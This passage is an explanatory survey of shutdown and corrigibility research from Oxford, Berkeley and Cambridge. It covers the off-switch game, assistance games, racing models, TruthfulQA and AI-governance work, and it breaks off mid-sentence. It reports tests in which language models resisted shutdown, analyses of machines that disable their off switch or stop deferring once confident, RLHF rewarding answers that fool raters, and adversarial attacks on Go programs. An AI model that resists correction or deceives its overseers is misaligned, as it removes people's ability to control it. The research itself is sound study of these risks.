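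"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, someone has to shut it down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This cuts the average reward for fetching a box to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot may learn to stay indoors even though its owners only wanted to keep it dry.

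Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, such as making it stop at once. A learning system is "safely interruptible" if it still learns the behaviour that would be best with no further interruptions. Some interruptions must fail at random early in training, because a robot always stopped at the same door would never learn what was behind it. The chance that an interruption works then rises towards certainty.

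An algorithm's safety depends on how it estimates the value of an action. The paper compares two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both add the immediate reward to the estimated value of the next action, multiplied by a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less:

- **Q-learning:** reward + γ × the value of the *best* next action
- **Sarsa:** reward + γ × the value of the next action the agent *actually takes*

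If the best next action is worth 1 but a person forces the robot to do something worth 0, Q-learning still uses the 1, so the interruption does not distort its estimate. Sarsa uses the 0 and can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by slightly changing Sarsa's update to use an action its normal policy would have chosen, even when a person has forced a different one.

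In "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved that Q-learning and a modified version of Sarsa are safely interruptible if the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it keeps trying every action in every state. They also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. This was a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

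Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every algorithm could be made safe this way, including policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. That gap matters more now because developers often use such methods to train language models. They also assumed that the designers had chosen the right reward, but many alignment problems start with choosing the wrong one.

Later results have made the wider problem look harder. In 2015 Nate Soares, Armstrong and two colleagues set out five conditions for a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a class of environments where agents can switch themselves off or tamper with their rewards.

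Language models have also resisted shutdown in tests. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) names Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that did. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes priority over user messages.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that existing arguments don't show that it is difficult to prevent a catastrophe by shutting down AI systems, at least without substantial further assumptions and evidence. Thorstad also thinks that worry about this problem has led researchers to solutions that make AI systems perform much worse.

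### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the danger that developers will leave out safety measures, such as an off switch, to save time. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists it as a technical report from 2013, and a journal published it in 2016.

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability, c, and then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and the losers' precautions don't affect that probability.

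The teams also differ in enmity, e, which is how much they mind losing. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. A team with an e of 0 therefore does not care who wins, while one with an e of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader took full precautions, the rival could win by setting its safety just below 0.8. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.8 to the rival, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win.

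The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.4, the level at which it is no longer worth overtaking. To win, the rival would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, and letting the leader win is already worth 0.2 to it (half of 0.4). The chance of disaster is then 60%.

In this two-team case, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 1. Raising enmity to 1 increases the chance of disaster to 80%, and lowering it to 0.2 removes the risk.

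Information also affects the chance of disaster. The table shows the average chance, calculated from the model, for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, including its own | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Teams that know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities all choose the same safety level. Once a team can learn that it is weak, it has a reason to cut precautions to catch up, and stronger teams have to allow for that. Armstrong and his co-authors concluded that the danger grows as the teams know more, but the table only partly supports this. At an enmity of 0.5, disaster is less likely when a team knows its rival's capability as well as its own, because a team with a large lead then knows it has time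 to be careful.

More competitors can also make things worse. With enmity at 1 and no information, a third team raises the risk from 50% to 67%.

Nobody can measure enmity or safety on these scales, so the percentages are not useful as forecasts. The model also covers only a single race with one winner, and leaves out inspections and agreements between teams. It is most useful for showing that a race can be dangerous even when every team would prefer to avoid a disaster.

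### Experiments and TruthfulQA

Owain Evans brought the institute's research closer to working AI systems. In *Trial without Error* (2017), he, William Saunders and two colleagues had a person watch a program learning Atari games and block any disastrous move. After about four hours, they trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions. The second program prevented every disaster when dangerous moves were easy to recognise, but in a harder case the first program found situations in which the second failed to block them. The researchers also calculated that the method would need far too much human labour in more complex environments.

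Evans and Dafoe also worked with Katja Grace on a 2017 survey of AI experts. Sandberg reports that the respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. He warns that such surveys show little consensus and that even experts are poor at this kind of forecasting.

The best-known result of this empirical work is TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Evans released it in 2021. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. They chose questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. (It does not give you arthritis.)

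To make the test difficult, the researchers tried draft questions on GPT-3, then a leading language model, and removed most of those it reliably answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without trying them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it contained no false statements, so a model could pass by declining to comment. The researchers therefore also measured how informative the answers were.

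The best model in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same type. Lin and her colleagues suggested that larger models were better at imitating human writing, including its mistakes. If so, making models bigger would not be enough to make them truthful.

Those scores are now out of date, and a high score means less than it once did. The questions have been online for years, so models may have been trained on them. In 2025 Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could give the right answer almost 80% of the time in the original multiple-choice version, without using the question. Evans and his colleagues released a new version to fix this.

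Major developers still use the benchmark, according to Asterisk. It remains a reasonable check for popular misconceptions but a poor test of honesty in general, because a model could answer questions about knuckles correctly and still mislead a user about whether it had finished a task.

### Drexler's case against assuming agents

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thought many AI safety researchers were wrong to assume that advanced AI would be an agent with goals of its own. Bostrom's arguments and most of the work on off switches rely on this assumption. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of superintelligence without building such an agent.

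Companies usually want AI to do particular jobs, such as translating a document or designing a chip. Drexler calls these jobs services, and each can be limited in scope, budget and time. A large enough collection of services could do almost anything, including develop new services. AI could therefore speed up its own development without any one system rewriting itself. People could also have one system propose a plan and others check it for flaws, then decide for themselves whether to go ahead.

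The difficulty is that agents are useful, since someone who wants a complicated job done may not want to approve every step. Tarsney expects people to build increasingly agentic systems, partly because such systems can replace human workers. He notes that developers can turn a language model into an agent by having it make a plan and connecting it to software that carries the plan out.

Sandberg says the report anticipated many later developments. That seems fair for early language models, which mostly answered one request at a time, but less so for the agents built from them. Drexler never claimed that agents were impossible, so his argument still supports choosing limited systems where they are sufficient.

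### AI governance

AI services without goals of their own could still do great harm if people misused them. The institute had studied such political problems before, but they became the subject of a research programme in 2017, when the political scientist Allan Dafoe arrived to set up the Governance of AI Program. The programme became the institute's largest team before leaving Oxford in 2021.

Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) listed questions for the new field. Some were technical, such as how quickly AI might improve and whether outsiders could check that developers kept their promises. Others were political, such as who would gain or lose from AI and how it might affect the balance of power between countries. Dafoe also asked what good institutions for governing AI would look like if governments were willing to build them. He worried about lasting totalitarian rule and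 war between great powers as well as AI systems with the wrong goals.

The team's research was more concrete than this agenda. In 2018 Jeffrey Ding used Chinese sources to study China's AI strategy and disputed several popular beliefs about its competition with the United States. His index of AI potential gave China 17 points out of 100 and the United States 33. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share any extraordinarily large profits with the rest of humanity. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failure of the 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology to find lessons for AI.

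*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the institute's most prominent policy report, came out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Miles Brundage of the institute and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the writing, with 24 co-authors from universities, companies such as OpenAI and other groups. The report covers only about the following five years and leaves out superintelligence.

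*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* mainly argued that AI would make attacks cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people. For example, a fraudster might spend hours researching one victim and writing a convincing personal message, while an AI system could do the same for thousands of people. The report also considered attacks with drones and the use of fake videos in politics. It recommended that AI researchers work more closely with governments and learn from computer security, where people often delay publishing a weakness until someone has fixed it.

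This last idea was controversial because AI researchers usually published their work openly. Sandberg notes that Bostrom had already written in 2017 about the costs and benefits of openness. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might misuse it. It released that version in November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones.

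## Berkeley's research: machines that are uncertain about what people want

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley had a narrower focus than the Oxford institute. It organised its research around the idea that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to ask them, learn from them and let them switch it off.

### Russell's three principles

Russell objects that the "standard model" works only when people give the machine a complete and correct objective, which they can rarely do. His textbook with Peter Norvig gives the example of a vacuuming robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again.

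Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, said the same thing was already happening on social media, where programs choose what people see in order to maximise "engagement". He blamed these programs for pushing people towards extremes, although researchers disagree about how large the effect is. He proposed three principles to replace the standard model:

1. The machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer.
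2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour provides evidence about them.

Under the first principle, staying switched on is useful to the machine only if it helps people. The second gives it a reason to be careful, and the third lets it learn what people want from their behaviour. Behaviour includes both what people say and what they do, so pressing an off switch is evidence of what someone wants.

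### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Russell had worked since the 1990s on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward that would explain a given behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) pointed out two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might learn to want coffee itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the goal of helping the person get what they want. The harder problem is that the method assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if the robot were not there. Someone teaching the robot might instead explain each step and show it where they keep the spare coffee.

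Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors therefore described the situation as a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. Researchers now usually call this kind of game an assistance game. It has these parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the world
- **A<sup>H</sup>** and **A<sup>R</sup>**, the actions open to the human and the robot
- **T(s′ | s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>)**, the probability that state s′ comes next
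- **Θ**, the possible values of a hidden parameter θ, which describes what the human wants
- **R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)**, the reward that both players receive
- **P₀(s₀, θ)**, the initial probabilities of different states and preferences, which both players know
- **γ**, the discount factor for later rewards

At the start, only the human sees θ. The players then act, see what the other has done and move to the next state. Both want to maximise the same expected total:

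E[Σ γ<sup>t</sup> R(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sup>H</sup><sub>t</sub>, a<sup>R</sup><sub>t</sub>; θ)]

The human and the robot share a reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even if no one makes teaching or learning a separate goal.

An example about office supplies shows why this can change what the human does. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

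If θ is 0.49, she likes staples slightly more. If she thinks only about her own turn, she will make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would then infer only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate would be 0.25, so it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she made one of each, the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.02 on her own turn and gain 4.1 on the robot's.

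In this example, she should make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences. The robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach it than after ones that simply earned the most reward.

But the robot has to know how the person is choosing. If she chooses one paperclip and one staple, she may value them exactly equally, or she may be teaching the robot and value them almost equally. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done with other preferences. The best solution to the 2016 game assumes that the two players can agree on their strategies in advance, which the game's inventors admitted was not feasible with real people.

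### The off-switch game

The same four researchers used this approach to study shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In the game, a robot considering an action can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. If the person always knows which case is true, the options compare as follows:

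| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the person | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Asking is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e. The average value of asking becomes

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

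If the person errs 10% of the time, asking is still worth 5. At 40%, asking is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better by acting without asking.

This result follows from the rule that, when the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot should ask if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, and the person is wrong with probability e, acting is worth 20p − 10 and asking is worth 10p − 10e. Asking is therefore better when e is less than 1 − p.

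Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, if the person is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives. Asking is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good. Armstrong's method at Oxford made a machine indifferent to its off switch, but this robot has a reason to keep the switch working.

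They also gave a formula for people who make mistakes. If the robot's belief about the action's value has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to ask is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′ is how much more likely the person is to approve the action as its value rises, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot should ask when Δ is positive. More uncertainty makes asking more attractive if the person's answers depend on what is good for them.

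Sometimes the robot should not ask. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. A robot that is much less sure than the evidence warrants is also less useful, because it will keep asking when it could have helped. This loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

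### Mistakes, lies and misunderstandings

The general result assumes that the person always knows what they want and communicates it perfectly. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) uses an example adapted from Russell to show how quickly the result can fail without that assumption. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob treats the hotel's value to her as equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, which implies a 90% chance that she would want it.

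Booking the hotel at once is worth 40 on average, while asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if she always gives the right answer. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. An error rate that high seems quite plausible, because Alice might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, or Rob might mishear her.

Someone could reply that Rob is right to trust the better evidence, as the car is with the toddler. Neth accepts that trusting it can be rational, but only if Rob started with sensible beliefs about what Alice wants. Russell's approach was meant to help designers who could not write down the right objective, but Neth suspects that writing down the right starting beliefs is just as hard.

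Neth also questions the proof's assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Exact updating takes too much computation in many large problems, so real machines will have to approximate it. Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that AI is beneficial, because the strong assumptions that make interesting proofs possible may be false of real systems, and weaker assumptions that cover more systems prove little.

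Thorstad is more hopeful about extreme cases, because an urgent request to shut down is evidence that something may be about to go badly wrong. A machine that cares about people should then treat continuing as much riskier. He compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found, but drops it when told to.

The size of the possible harm supports Thorstad's view. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of being worth +10 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting without asking is worth −0.1 on average, while asking a person who is wrong with probability e is worth 9.9 − 19.9e. The robot should therefore ask even a person who is wrong 49% of the time. This works only if the robot's estimates include the possibility of disaster.

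### Errors in the machine's model

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey describes a robot that does not realise its programmers may have made a mistake. The robot can take a safe action, which gains 1, or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the risky action either gains 2 or loses 50. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error and told the robot that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

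A robot with this error thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is uncertain about what the person wants, but both values are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. There is a 5% chance that the programmers have made the error and θ is 1. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5, which is more than the person could gain even if everything else went perfectly. An off switch does not help, because the robot sees no reason to obey it.

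Carey showed that people can get a positive average result, 0.9, if programmers make the robot obey shutdown orders whatever it believes. Even that fails if the robot can avoid the situation where people can stop it. He recommended making shutdown depend on one small piece of software that people have checked, so that they do not have to get the machine's whole model of human preferences right.

Some Berkeley researchers were less worried about machines disobeying people. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described a debate over disobedience, citing Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley for the view that it was "a feature" and Carey for the view that it was "a bug". Milli's group argued that a robot can sometimes help people more by not following a mistaken order. They also proposed that the robot obey for a while, then check how well its model predicts the person's orders. Carey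 replied that a system protected against some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has other kinds.

*Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Tom Everitt, later made the requirements more precise. It gives four conditions that together are enough to ensure that this kind of machine shuts down when it should. One is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, and another is that the machine knows what the person has observed. These conditions are hard to meet in an emergency, when people may be confused or acting on information the machine does not have.

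### After the machine has learned

A machine that defers to people because it is uncertain should defer less as it learns. In the off-switch example, the robot starts out 60% sure and will ask anyone with an error rate below 40%. Once it is 99% sure, it will ask only someone with an error rate below 1%.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into an objection to the whole approach. A machine could observe people until it has learned all it can, and then act without them instead of letting them shut it down. The argument is associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors had seen a similar problem. In their game, the robot's only new information comes from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

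Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is willing to learn which colour that is because it is unsure, but it has no doubt that it should make paperclips.

The danger comes from a machine that has become confident and wrong, since one that has really learned what people want no longer needs correction. In the dangerous case, the objection is largely the same as Carey's. It is still serious, because many people wanted an off switch precisely to protect them from a failure to teach the machine the right values.

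### When the machine has information that the person lacks

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a person and a machine see different parts of a situation, deference can fail even if the person is perfectly rational and the machine's model is correct. Russell was a co-author, so this criticism came from within the center.

In their example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

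| User's system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 should refuse and a user with version 2.0 should agree, for an average of 1. They do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. Older code can do little harm, and the user can now infer from being asked that the code is new.

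Garber and colleagues found that giving the user more information can sometimes make the assistant ask less often, as can giving the assistant less information. Allowing limited communication can also make the assistant defer less. If it can tell the user everything it knows, however, it can safely leave the decision to them.

The assistant in this example does nothing against the user's interests, since skipping the question produces a better result on average. A designer who wants the machine to ask every time therefore has to accept a worse average result. That may be sensible when a mistake would be irreversible, but it means that always deferring sometimes conflicts with being as helpful as possible.

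### Conflicting and changing preferences

The off-switch game involves only one person. With two people, if an action were worth +10 to one and −10 to the other, the machine could not satisfy both, and the result might depend on who could reach the switch.

Russell treats the single person as a starting point and points out that philosophers and social scientists have studied group decisions for thousands of years. The center extended a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi on when a group's decisions should maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Its version allows the members to have different beliefs about the world. Someone still has to choose the weights, and people have a reason to exaggerate how much they care. In 2022 the center had some unpublished work on rules to encourage honesty, so it had only begun to answer the objection.

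*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the deeper criticism that if some values cannot be measured on a common scale, even one person may have no single utility function for a machine to discover. A machine that is uncertain only about which utility function someone has still assumes that they have one. One response is to extend the theory to people who cannot compare some of their options, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) does.

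Preferences can also change over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies an assistant that plays many rounds with someone whose preferences may differ from one round to the next. But the model fixes the whole sequence of preferences before the game begins, so the assistant can't affect them. The model therefore doesn't cover Russell's worry about social media, that it might be easier for a program to change what people want than to give them what they want now.

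### An assistant that plays Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. The 2016 paper had shown how to turn the game into a planning problem for one decision-maker, but that problem became enormous as the number of possible preferences grew. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues made the calculation exponentially easier by using the fact that the person already knows their own preferences. Their method also did not assume that the person was perfectly rational.

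Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *AssistanceZero*. They built an assistant that helps someone build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. The player can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant has to work it out by watching the player. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. The player and the assistant both gain one point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

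A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place or break a block were wrong. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, along with another change to its training, helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could be dangerous, since an assistant might stop the player from building so that it could earn the reward itself.

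Their solution extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. The assistant uses these predictions to search through possible future moves.

The assistant also needed someone to practise with. The researchers recorded five people during 18 building sessions and trained a model to imitate them. On its own, this model built too slowly, so they combined it with a planning method until it worked at about the speed of a real player. They then compared several assistants over 1,000 simulated games:

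| Assistant | Building actions by the simulated player | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | — |
| Predicts what the player would do | 240 | 2% |
| Imitates an expert human helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen real people then built a house alone and with three different helpers, without being told anything about the helpers. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that imitated an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also significantly reduced the number of building actions they needed. Players liked how it learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player removed one or two blocks, it often removed the other extra blocks.

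This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a huge number of possible goals, although 16 people is a small sample. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with the full method that companies use to train chatbots, because that method was hard to apply to the game. They tested how helpful the assistant was, but not whether it would let someone switch it off. The players also had an exact plan in front of them, while people in real life often have only a rough idea of what they want.

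### Go and the 2022 workshop

AssistanceZero relies on deep learning, and another Berkeley project had shown that even very strong deep learning systems can have surprising weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues, including Russell, used an adversarial policy, an opponent trained to exploit a particular system's weaknesses, to beat Go programs that play better than any human. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, called the winning strategy "silly" and said that no human would fall for it.

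The result is a reason not to judge a system only by how well it usually performs. A Go program can beat the best human players and still lose to a strategy that a person would easily recognise as bad. Russell took this as support for designing AI so that people can prove it will behave well in unexpected situations. The result shows why such proofs would be valuable, but gives little reason to think they are possible for large neural networks.

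From 7 to 9 October 2022 the center held a workshop on this subject in Berkeley, its first with government funding, which came from the US National Science Foundation. The 51 attendees included specialists in AI, programming languages and safety engineering, as well as philosophers, lawyers and people from industry and government. The aim was to write a research agenda for building AI systems that people could verify. Participants in a related online workshop that autumn discussed ethical principles and how to include people in the design of AI.

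OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and companies began competing to build larger language models, whose inner workings even their developers did not understand. Tegmark and others later proposed similar ideas under the name "guaranteed-safe AI".

### Publishing at mainstream conferences

Russell wanted ordinary AI researchers to adopt the new model, so the center sent most of its papers to the field's most selective conferences. The paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2016. *The Off-Switch Game* was in the main programme of IJCAI, a general AI conference, in 2017. The Go paper appeared at ICML, another machine learning conference, in 2023, and the Minecraft paper appeared there in 2025.

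The center produced 54 papers in the 18 months to the end of 2021. Russell believed its conference papers had helped make AI safety respectable within mainstream AI. That is plausible, because reviewers at these conferences had to judge the mathematics and experiments whether or not they worried about superintelligence. Publishing there would also help doctoral students get academic jobs.

Assistance games gained respectability more easily than they changed how people build AI. Nine years after the first paper, Laidlaw and colleagues still described them as "a poorly studied method for training AI assistants". They blamed the difficulty of the calculations and the need for a good model of human behaviour.

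### What survives in language models

Many companies have trained chatbots with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers to the same question, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. The developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

This follows Russell's third principle, since the reward model learns from human choices and nobody has to write down a complete definition of a good answer. The similarity does not show that companies got the idea from Berkeley. The second principle is mostly absent, because the language model is trained to earn the highest score it can, and that score is a fixed objective much like those in the standard model.

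Laidlaw and colleagues describe two problems that result. If an answer fools the people comparing it with others, training rewards the model for fooling them. The method also usually judges one reply at a time, so a model has little reason to ask a question that would improve a later answer.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that designers should stop using models that give a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. If people sometimes make mistakes, a machine that is certain about what they want will have a reason to bypass them. A reward model can estimate the chance that someone will prefer one answer to another, but that does not give the language model a measure of how likely the reward model is to be wrong.

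Laidlaw and his co-authors have suggested a way to train language models with assistance games. One language model would play a user with a task that the assistant could not see, and the two would talk until the user ended the conversation. Another model would then judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This would encourage the assistant to ask questions, and fooling the user would not earn it a good score. They had not tested the idea when they published it. Its success would depend on how closely the simulated user resembled a real one and on whether the assistant could fool the judge.

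Other researchers have since applied part of the theory to language models. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses an assistance game to decide whether an AI agent should ask a user what they mean or continue with the task. The agent considers several aims the user might have and uses a language model to simulate how a user with each aim would respond.

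## Cambridge's research: foresight, policy and the study of intelligence

The philosophers, psychologists, political scientists and computer scientists at the two Cambridge centres mostly study how people govern, measure and imagine AI. Few of them have worked on making a machine pursue what people want. They have never had a common theory like the mathematical model Berkeley's researchers shared.

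### Why Cambridge has two centres

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened in 2012 to study threats to humanity's survival, so its staff have always worked on climate change, disease and war as well as AI. In 2017, they brought scientists and officials together to discuss how to keep the Biological Weapons Convention up to date with new technology. They also helped set up a group in the British parliament on the interests of future generations.

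The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence grew out of the older centre's work on AI. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh said the new centre would build on research into the risks of high-level AI and "place those concerns in a broader context". It focuses on AI and covers many of its effects, from unfair software to the possible arrival of superintelligence.

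The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence began with partners at the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Its programmes have covered the ethics of AI, public trust, the nature of intelligence and the stories people tell about machines. The two centres overlap, and some researchers, such as Shahar Avin, have held posts at both.

### The rhetoric of an AI race

Armstrong's model at Oxford assumed a race and calculated how dangerous it would be. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) asked what happens when people keep describing AI development as a race. Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former British diplomat, worked at the Leverhulme centre, so the paper had an author from each Cambridge centre.

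They accepted that talk of an AI race reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small number of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they considered the risks of this talk as well as the risks of a race itself. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to start racing too, even if the belief is false.

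Armstrong's model suggests that hostile rhetoric could make a disaster more likely even if nobody's technology changed, because it would raise enmity (how much each team minds losing).

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation rather than a race, and considered how researchers could help. The paper shared the best-paper award at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society, but politicians and companies continued to talk about a race.

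Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in an unpublished paper with three co-authors. One of them drew on it for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer. The article describes how American companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation and for government contracts. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. OpenAI's proposals for the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

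Ó hÉigeartaigh also disputes that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. China's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, which a serious national attempt to build AGI would probably require. He calls the idea of a race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

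The same article contains some contrary evidence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it. The evidence that Beijing is not running a crash programme is therefore stronger than the evidence that there is no race, since companies can race without being told to, as American ones have.

A legal critique in Lawfare raises a different objection, that a race has a finish line, while military competition over AI has no fixed end and rivals can quickly copy what a leader learns. This is a good argument against most talk of "winning", but a weaker one against people who think the first country to build a superintelligence could stop others from catching up, because that would be a finish line.

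### Intelligence Rising

In 2019, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that it was a mistake to divide the debate about AI into near-term and long-term camps. One reason is that early decisions can limit later ones. A country that lets its companies become extremely powerful while their products are fairly harmless may struggle to control the companies once the products are dangerous.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, lets people see this happen over an afternoon. Avin tried out an early version in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Oxford institute. He then developed it at Cambridge with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, and a larger group turned it into a structured game at Oxford in 2019.

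Four teams play two governments and two technology companies, usually from the United States and China. In each turn:

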